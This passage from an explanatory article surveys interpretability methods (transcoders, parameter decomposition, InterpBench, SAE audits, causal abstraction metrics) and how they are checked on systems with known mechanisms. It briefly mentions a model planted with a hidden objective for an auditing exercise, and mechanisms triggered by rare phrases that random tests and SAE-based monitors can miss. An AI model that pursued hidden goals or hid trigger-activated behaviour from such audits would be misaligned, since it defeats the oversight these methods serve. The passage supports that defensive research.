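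The paper traces the error to the training objective. Adding a second-layer feature incurs a full extra penalty, but extending an existing feature to more layers adds little to the penalty, because it depends on the combined length of all the vectors the feature writes. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers has a combined length of √4 = 2, whereas four separate features that each write one such vector have a total length of 4.

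The study also looked for signs of the same bias in language models. In GPT-2 small, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while single-layer transcoders had similar numbers across layers. In Gemma-2-2B, nearly all of the contributions to the output came from the first two layers with a cross-layer transcoder, but they were spread evenly with single-layer transcoders.

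The choice of tool can change the explanation. When Gemma recites a common software licence that includes the phrase "sublicense, and/or sell", the cross-layer graph suggests it has memorised the text. The single-layer graph also contains features for lists of present-tense verbs. These features responded to 11 of 20 new, unrelated prompts with such lists and to none of 20 controls. Suppressing them changed "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on a licence the researchers had made up.

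This is good evidence that Gemma has a general mechanism for verb lists and that the cross-layer transcoder missed it. It doesn't show how much that mechanism contributes when the model recites the licence. The researchers acknowledge that the cross-layer graph could be the more accurate one here, since there is no known answer for Gemma to check it against. They also note that a lookup table is easy to build for 16 inputs but may not be feasible for a task with many more.

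They suggest penalising what a feature writes to each layer separately, or letting each feature write only to the next few layers, but they had not tested either remedy systematically. In an informal trial on a Qwen 3 model, the separate penalty made little difference to the imbalance between layers. A researcher with an existing graph can test a suspected shortcut by blocking the information that one layer passes to the next. The behaviour should persist if the later layer only repeats the feature, but fail if that layer uses the feature to compute something new.

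### Splitting the network's own weights

A transcoder is a new network, so it can always contain something that the original does not. Parameter decomposition avoids this by dividing up the original network's weights. If W stands for all the weights, the method looks for components P₁, P₂ and so on, such that

W = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

Many sets of components sum to the network's weights, and most of these sets are meaningless. The method therefore also requires each component to be simple and as few as possible to be needed on any one input. Researchers check which components are needed by removing the others and running the network, so the training objective includes an intervention.

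The pattern of necessary components distinguishes formula A from formula B, which outputs alone can't do. If we treat the weights behind each term as one component, a network that uses formula A needs neither component on (1, 1), because both terms are 0. A network that uses formula B needs both on the same input, since removing either one changes the output.

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition. For each input, the method uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters to the output. It keeps the k components that matter most, runs the network with only those, and penalises any difference from the original output. A further penalty favours components that span few layers and have low rank, meaning that their matrices read from and write to few directions. The method separated known mechanisms in several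 toy models, including one with features in superposition.

This version was too expensive and too sensitive to its settings for practical use, according to Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*. Their replacement divides each weight matrix into rank-one pieces. Instead of estimating importance from gradients, it trains a function that gives each piece an importance g between 0 and 1 for every input. It then keeps a random fraction m of each piece,

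m = g + (1 − g)·r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with an importance of 1 stays intact. A piece with an importance of 0 can end up at any strength from zero to full. Training penalises changes in the output and also penalises high importance, so the function has to call a piece unimportant whenever the network can do without it.

The random fractions matter because errors can cancel. In formula B on (1, 1), removing both terms gives 0 − 0 = 0, which is the correct output. A test that always removed both together would wrongly count them as unnecessary. If a random draw halves the first term and leaves the second unchanged, the output is 1 − 2 = −1, which exposes the mistake. With formula A, no draw changes the output on this input.

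Causal scrubbing works on a similar principle, but it tests a hypothesis that a person has already stated, whereas here the test shapes the decomposition from the start. Goodfire, the interpretability company where Bushnaq and colleagues work, reports that the stochastic method recovered the known mechanisms of toy models much more reliably than its predecessor. A later extension handled a toy transformer with induction heads.

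### Adversarial removal in a language model

Random removal can also miss errors in a decomposition, because the effects of the removed pieces can cancel. Suppose a decomposition wrongly marks 100 pieces as unnecessary, when 50 of them each raise the output by 0.01 and the other 50 each lower it by 0.01. Removing a random fraction of each piece usually shifts the output by only about 0.03, but removing just the 50 that raise it lowers the output by 0.5. Similarly, in the tests of the name-prediction circuit, random sets of heads revealed little, while a search for the worst sets revealed large gaps.

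Goodfire's 2026 successor, adversarial parameter decomposition, adds such a search to training. It looks for the pieces marked as unnecessary whose removal would damage the output most, and trains the decomposition to withstand that removal. Goodfire applied it to the weight matrices of a language model with 67 million parameters. The company says it could identify algorithms in attention layers even when they were spread across several heads, and could edit the model's behaviour without further training.

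The attention result addresses a gap in attribution graphs, which take attention patterns as given. The edits are also useful evidence because they test the components on a task other than the one that produced them. But the model is tiny by current standards, and nobody has yet shown that the method works on one comparable to Claude 3.5 Haiku, so its results can't be compared directly with those of attribution graphs.

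### What the removal tests leave open

Because the components add up to the original weights, it is tempting to conclude that they must be the network's real parts. The removal tests, however, cover only the inputs used in training. Suppose a network computes y = x₁ + x₂ + x₃, and x₃ is always 0 in the training data. Its weights are (1, 1, 1), and they can be split in at least two ways:

(1, 0, 1) + (0, 1, 0)

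(1, 0, 0) + (0, 1, 1)

Both splits have the right sum, consist of rank-one parts, and pass every removal test on the training data. But if someone deletes the first component and x₃ is then 1, the first split implies that the network will ignore x₃, while the second implies that it won't. A developer who deletes a component to remove a dangerous ability should therefore test the edited model on unusual inputs too.

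Passing an adversarial search also doesn't prove that no harmful combination of removals exists. With 100 removable pieces there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations, even before allowing for partial removal, and a search by gradient descent can miss the worst of them. In practice, the match with the original output is also approximate. The researcher decides how much error to accept in exchange for fewer active components, and a different decision could give different components.

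The stochastic and adversarial methods produce rank-one pieces, which may be smaller than a mechanism. Even a simple step may need one piece that reads its input in one matrix and another that writes its result in the next. Researchers then have to group the pieces, and the training objective does not determine how. In *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, Mayner kept the decomposition fixed and changed only the similarity measure used for grouping. He expected a measure based on how the pieces affect the output to work best, but the measure that recovered the published mechanisms of a small network was based on which pieces matter on the same inputs.

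Mayner named his preferred measure before seeing the scores, so the result is a failed prediction. For the small network, he could check each grouping against published mechanisms. The 67-million-parameter model has no such reference, and two groupings of the same pieces could both pass every removal test that the pieces pass, because grouping them changes neither the weights nor the outputs.

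## Tests on systems whose mechanism is known

Few networks have published mechanisms like those Mayner used to check his groupings. A more general test is to apply a method to a system that people designed, or trained to follow a design, and compare the result with the design.

### Removing transistors from a microprocessor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Engineers understand this chip at every level. It reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on the parts that carry it out, such as the registers, which store numbers, and the arithmetic unit, which adds them. The researchers used a simulation that tracks every wire and transistor and is accurate enough to run commercial video games.

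"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" treated three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as the chip's behaviours, removed one transistor at a time, and checked whether each game still started. Of the 3,510 transistors, 1,565 made no difference and 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 stopped only some of the games, and some of these looked specialised because only Donkey Kong or only Space Invaders seemed to need them.

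Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading", because no transistor is specific to a game. Each helps with a simple function, such as adding two binary digits. Suppose one transistor handles the carry into the highest digit, and only Donkey Kong adds numbers large enough to need that carry during startup. Removing the transistor would stop only Donkey Kong from starting, although any other program that adds large numbers also needs it.

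The simulated chip is deterministic and each removal was exact, so neither noise nor imprecise intervention explains the error. The removals had real effects, but the behaviours were too complex to reveal what each part did. The researchers suggest that removals would have been more informative if they could have made the processor repeat a single operation. The same applies to language models, where even a simple prompt involves many functions at once.

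However, this experiment tested only one way of using interventions. A researcher who already suspected that a group of transistors was an adder could have set its input wires to 3 and 5 and checked for 8 on its output wires. The result is therefore evidence against inferring a part's role from the behaviours that fail without it, but not against testing a role proposed in advance.

### Compiling a program into a transformer

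A processor has no attention heads or superposition, so researchers also build transformers with known mechanisms. Tracr, a compiler that David Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, turns a short program into the weights of a transformer without any training. The program is written in RASP, a language whose operations match what transformer layers can do. Tracr builds attention heads for operations that gather values from other positions in the input, and MLP blocks for operations that change the value at a single position. It gives each variable its own directions in the activations and places each operation after the ones it depends on.

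One such program ranks each number in a list by counting how many others are smaller. For the list 5, 2, 4, the ranks are 2, 0 and 1. To rank the 5, an attention head attends equally to the 2, the 4 and a marker at the start of the input, so the marker receives one third of the attention. If n numbers are smaller, the marker's share is 1/(n + 1), and an MLP block converts this share into n.

Researchers know exactly what a compiled network computes and where, but it is very different from a trained one. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that most of its weights and activations are zero, that none of its features are in superposition, and that the task uses only a small part of the activations. A method could do well on compiled networks just by ignoring whatever is zero.

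### Training a network to follow a circuit

To get more realistic test cases, Gupta and colleagues trained new networks to behave like the compiled ones. They assigned each attention head and MLP block in the compiled network to a component in the same layer of the new network. During training, they made matching interchange interventions in both networks and penalised any difference between their outputs. Geiger and colleagues had introduced this kind of training in 2022.

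The original version never intervenes on components outside the assigned circuit, so it can miss their effects on the output. Suppose a network should compute 3x + 2 in a single component. It might do so but also hold x and −x in two other components, and output the sum of all three. The extra components cancel, so the output is always correct, and swapping the assigned component's value for one from another run always gives the expected result. But if x is 1, replacing the value in the component that holds x with its value from a run where x is 5 changes the output from 5 to 5 + 5 − 1 = 9.

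Gupta and colleagues therefore added a penalty for such effects,

Σ_b Σ_s Loss(y_b, N(b; U ← s))

where y_b is the correct output for base input b, and N(b; U ← s) is the network's output after a component U from outside the circuit takes its value from source input s. They trained their 16 main networks until every swap in the validation data gave the expected output, both inside and outside the circuit. Without the extra penalty, some components outside the circuit had large effects. With it, the effects of components inside and outside the circuit were clearly separated.

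The full InterpBench collection contains 86 networks. All but one follow Tracr programs, and the last follows a simplified version of the name-prediction circuit with three kinds of attention head. Their weights resemble those of ordinary trained networks much more than Tracr's do, but the networks are small. The name-prediction network represents each token with 64 numbers, compared with 768 in GPT-2 small.

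### How circuit discovery methods scored

Gupta and colleagues used the 16 main networks to compare automatic methods for finding circuits. Because they knew which components belonged to each circuit, they could count each method's mistakes without relying on circuits that people had worked out by hand.

| Method | How it chooses the circuit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | removes connections one at a time and keeps those that matter to the output | among the best |
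| Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients | estimates each connection's effect from slopes at several points between two inputs | a strong rival to ACDC |
| Edge attribution patching | estimates each effect from the slope at one point | poor |
| Subnetwork probing on components | learns which components to keep by gradient descent | clearly worse than ACDC |

The difference between ACDC and subnetwork probing was statistically significant (p ≈ 0.0004), whereas an earlier comparison on circuits from the literature was much less clear. The results for the two versions of attribution patching are also consistent with Marks and colleagues' observation that a single slope can underestimate a feature's effect.

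More recent work suggests that networks of this kind are hard to produce. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) used the same training procedure to extend the benchmark with programs from another collection. Of 30 candidate programs, 21 produced networks that failed to reproduce the program's behaviour on new inputs, one did not compile within the time limit, and eight were usable. Different training settings might have worked for some of the others, but the benchmark currently covers only programs that networks can learn with this procedure. If those programs also have circuits that are easier to find, the benchmark's scores will overstate how well discovery methods work.

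### Matched features that never become active

InterpBench is not a good test of SAEs, because each network does only one task and has too few features for superposition. Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic activations contained thousands of overlapping features, but no network computed with them. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, a July 2026 preprint by Mohamed Abdessalem Bal, uses a toy network that stores features in superposition and produces an output from them.

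The network compresses 32 input features into eight numbers and then tries to rebuild the input:

h = Wx, x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each feature is zero 95% of the time. After training, the network had dropped the ten least important features and represented the other 22, each with a known direction in h. Bal trained TopK SAEs with 128 features on h and matched each known direction to the SAE direction with the highest cosine similarity, ignoring sign. Bal counted a known direction as recovered if that similarity was at least 0.90.

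He then tested the matches with interventions. For ablation, he gave the network inputs containing only one known feature, removed the matched SAE feature, and measured how much the known feature's output fell relative to the average change in the other outputs. For steering, he used inputs without the known feature, forced the SAE feature on, and compared the rise in the intended output with the changes in the others.

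The correlation between cosine similarity and the logarithm of the ablation ratio was 0.657, so closer matches tended to have more specific effects. But there were exceptions. In a deliberately poor SAE with 13 features active at a time, 17 of the 22 matches were inert, meaning that the SAE feature was never active when the known feature was present, so removing the SAE feature did nothing. Even in the best SAE, with four features active at a time, 2 of the 22 matches were inert, despite cosine similarities above 0.9999.

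In the preprint's abstract, Bal overstates the first result by saying that up to 77% of features that pass the recovery threshold are inert. The 77% is 17 of all 22 matches, and Bal reports only one of the 17 as passing the threshold, with a similarity of 0.92. The figure also depended heavily on the training run. When he retrained the poor SAE with settings that make the computation exactly reproducible, 18 matches passed the threshold and only 3 of those were inert. The best SAE again had 2 inert matches out of 22.

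### Features that can be written but not read

In the second run, every inert match above the threshold had the same cause. Two known features lay along the same line in opposite directions, and one SAE feature was the closest match for both. In the best SAE, this happened with features 1 and 8. If d is the direction for feature 1 and the other features are absent, then

h ≈ (x₁ − x₈)d

The matched SAE feature points along d, and the SAE cannot assign it a negative strength. It was active on every test input that contained only feature 1 and on none that contained only feature 8, so a monitor that relied on it to detect feature 8 would have missed every input in the second group. Steering still worked, because manually setting the strength to a negative value adds −d to the activation, which is how the network represents feature 8. Feature 8's output rose by 310 times the average change in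 the other outputs.

Bal calls this match read-inert but not write-inert. The distinction matters because monitoring requires knowing that a feature is active when its concept is present, while steering requires knowing what forcing it on will do, and passing one test doesn't guarantee passing the other.

The network can use a direction even when the match is inert. Here it uses −d to represent feature 8, so removing everything along the line, positive or negative, would erase that feature. The SAE may also have a second feature that detects feature 8. Without one, it could not reconstruct feature 8, because no non-negative multiple of d equals −d. If feature 8's direction has length one, this failure would add about 0.05 × 1/3 = 0.017 to the average squared error, because the feature is present 5% of the time and its average square when present is 1/3. That is more than the total error of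 SAEs with these settings, which was about 0.011. The rule that ignored signs may therefore have picked the wrong one of two SAE features.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, give some theoretical support for this explanation. They prove that one of the best possible SAEs for opposed pairs like this gives each direction its own feature, and they show that even this SAE fails when both features are present. If the features have strengths of 1.0 and 0.8, the activation along the line is 0.2, and the SAE outputs strengths of 0.2 and 0. Cui and colleagues conclude that SAEs generally cannot fully recover the true features unless those features are extremely sparse.

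However, strengths of 0.2 and 0 would produce the same activation, so the network's later layers could not distinguish the two cases either. The SAE has failed to recover the input, but it has not missed anything that the network could still use. Knowing a network's inputs therefore does not always tell us which variables it computes with.

Bal also tried the audit on a published SAE for one layer of GPT-2 small, with 83 concepts defined by example prompts. He lowered the threshold to 0.5 because the true directions were unknown. Seven concepts passed, and one of their matches was inert. With so few cases, the true rate of inert matches could be from under 1% to about 58%.

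### Which metrics reject a false explanation

The audit used interventions to check a geometric score, but scores based on interventions need checking too. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) collected ten simulated systems with accepted explanations and altered either the system or the explanation so the two no longer matched. They then tested whether each of more than thirty metrics accepted the correct explanations and rejected the false ones.

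The systems included a gas of interacting particles, predators and their prey, a gene network, electronic circuits, and a Tracr transformer that ranks numbers. They also included the MOS 6502 processor again, with descriptions of its transistors, logic gates and instructions. The false explanation of the transformer ranked the numbers in reverse, and the false explanation of the gene network linked a signal to the wrong cells. For the processor, the researchers left the explanation unchanged but broke the simulated chip by fixing one digit of a register at 0. For an adding circuit, they inverted an intermediate value in the explanation and then reversed the error in a later step, so the final answer was still correct.

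Metrics that compare outputs, sensitivity to inputs or the information in internal states did not reliably detect the false explanations. Metrics based on causal abstraction did better, and the most successful was the causal abstraction error (CAE), which Méloux and colleagues introduced. To compute it, a researcher sets some of the explanation's variables to chosen values, sets the corresponding parts of the system to matching values, and runs both. The error is the average difference between the explanation's variables and the values translated from the system. Unlike interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), CAE also compares intermediate variables. The full version sometimes also randomly changes parts of the system that the explanation treats as irrelevant.

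They also devised six tests of specific mistakes, most of which cannot be detected by watching the system run normally:

| Mistake in the explanation | IIA | CAE without random changes to omitted parts | Full CAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores a resource that scales the output | missed | missed | detected |
| Ignores a backup path | missed | missed | detected |
| Gets an intermediate value wrong but corrects for it later | missed | detected | detected |
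| Adds a causal link that doesn't exist | detected | detected | detected |
| Is wrong about states that no input produces | detected | detected | detected |
| Leaves out a causal link that does exist | missed | detected | detected |

The third mistake illustrates Palumbo and colleagues' objection to comparing only final outputs. The system computes m = 2x and then z = m + 3, while in the explanation m = 3x and z = (2/3)m + 3. If a researcher copies m from a run where x is 4 into a run where x is 1, both give z = 11. The researcher can detect the error only by comparing m itself, which is 8 in the system and 12 in the explanation.

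Two of the IIA results are surprising. IIA detected the mistake about the unreachable states, even though swaps between ordinary runs never produce those states. It failed to detect the missing link, even though copying in a different m changes the system's output but not the explanation's. These two results may therefore depend on how the researchers implemented IIA. Its failure to detect the first three mistakes is expected from its definition.

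The success of CAE also needs some qualification because the same researchers designed the metric and the tests. They suggest that future versions include systems from other groups and possibly blind evaluations. Random changes to omitted parts were possible in at most two of the ten main systems, so the evidence for including these changes comes mostly from the six special tests. CAE also requires a complete translation between the system's states and the explanation's variables, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently contrived translation could still pass.

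In a neural network, random changes could lead CAE to reject a correct account of normal behaviour. In the three-unit network, where y = h₁ + 2·h₃ and h₃ is always 0 on natural inputs, one explanation might be that only unit 1 carries the signal. Adding noise to unit 3 changes y, and the full CAE would count that change as an error in the explanation. The penalty used to train InterpBench's networks would find no error, because it replaces unit 3 with its value on another natural input, which is also 0. The choice between these tests depends on whether a dormant pathway counts as part of the causal structure, which is also the question in the dispute over Makelov and colleagues' illusion.

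### Realism and certainty

Researchers can be certain of a network's mechanism only if they build it themselves, but a mechanism built that way may be unlike anything that ordinary training produces. Planting a behaviour in a language model only partly solves this problem. In the auditing exercise that Marks describes, the organisers knew the model's hidden objective, but they could not infer from this which internal variables the model used to pursue it.

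InterpBench's networks learn by gradient descent, but their training discourages anything outside the chosen circuit from affecting the output. GPT-2 small was trained without this restriction. It has backup name movers and seems to spread information about name order across several heads. A discovery method based on the assumption that each step has one location would therefore have an advantage on InterpBench that it might not have on GPT-2 small.

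The mechanism of an InterpBench network is less certain than that of a Tracr network. A Tracr network follows its program by construction, but the evidence that an InterpBench network follows its circuit comes from swaps on a sample of inputs. Gupta and colleagues note that components outside the circuit may behave differently on inputs outside the task. They also compare only final outputs after each swap, so they could miss an error in an intermediate value that a later step corrects. Researchers who test methods on these more realistic networks therefore rely partly on the same kind of evidence they are trying to evaluate.

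Researchers can check whether a method behaves similarly on designed and ordinary networks. Gupta and colleagues removed the components that ACDC marked as unimportant at different thresholds and measured the effect on accuracy. In 11 randomly chosen tasks, the results for ordinary networks correlated more strongly with those for InterpBench networks than with those for networks compiled with Tracr. This supports using InterpBench instead of Tracr networks to compare methods, but it doesn't show that ACDC finds the right circuit in an ordinary network.

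### What a pass or a failure means for large models

A failure on a known system is enough to disprove a general claim about what a test can show. The microprocessor experiment showed that removing a part can stop only one behaviour even when the part is not specialised for it. Likewise, Bal's opposed pairs show that an SAE feature can have a nearly perfect cosine similarity to its match without detecting it. Both conclusions apply to language models, because they concern what can be inferred from the evidence in any system.

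A failure is much weaker evidence of how often the problem occurs in large models. The number of inert matches in Bal's poor SAE changed greatly after retraining, even with the same toy network and the same settings for SAE size and sparsity. A method could also fail because of a peculiarity of the test system. Failure is most worrying when the known system is easier than a language model in the respects that affect the method. For example, if a method cannot find a circuit when each step has one location, it is unlikely to do better when the steps are spread across many components.

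Passing such a test shows that a method can find a particular kind of mechanism. The tests also help researchers catch mistakes in their own code. Bal's first steering program pushed some features in the wrong direction and measured no effect. He discovered the bug because he had a test case with a known answer. In a language model, he might have taken the same result as evidence that the features had no causal role.

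When a method succeeds on a system whose mechanism is known, researchers need to identify the conditions that made it succeed and check whether they still hold in a large model. Attribution patching with integrated gradients, for instance, works only if its estimates are close to the real effects. Researchers can test this in a language model by intervening on a random sample of connections and comparing the measured effects with the estimates. When no such check exists, as with the size of the pieces that parameter decomposition finds, success on toy models justifies trying the method on a language model but not accepting its results.

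Even a good metric can miss rare errors if researchers test too few cases. Méloux and colleagues found that about 30 interventions were enough to detect most of their false explanations. They then tried an explanation of the ranking transformer that was wrong only when the first number in the list was the smallest. This happened less often in longer lists, and the number of interventions needed to detect the error rose in proportion. If an explanation of a language model were wrong on one input in a million, researchers would need about three million random tests for a 95% chance of seeing an error. Random tests are unlikely to reveal a mechanism that responds only to a rare trigger phrase, so researchers would have to search for inputs that might activate it.
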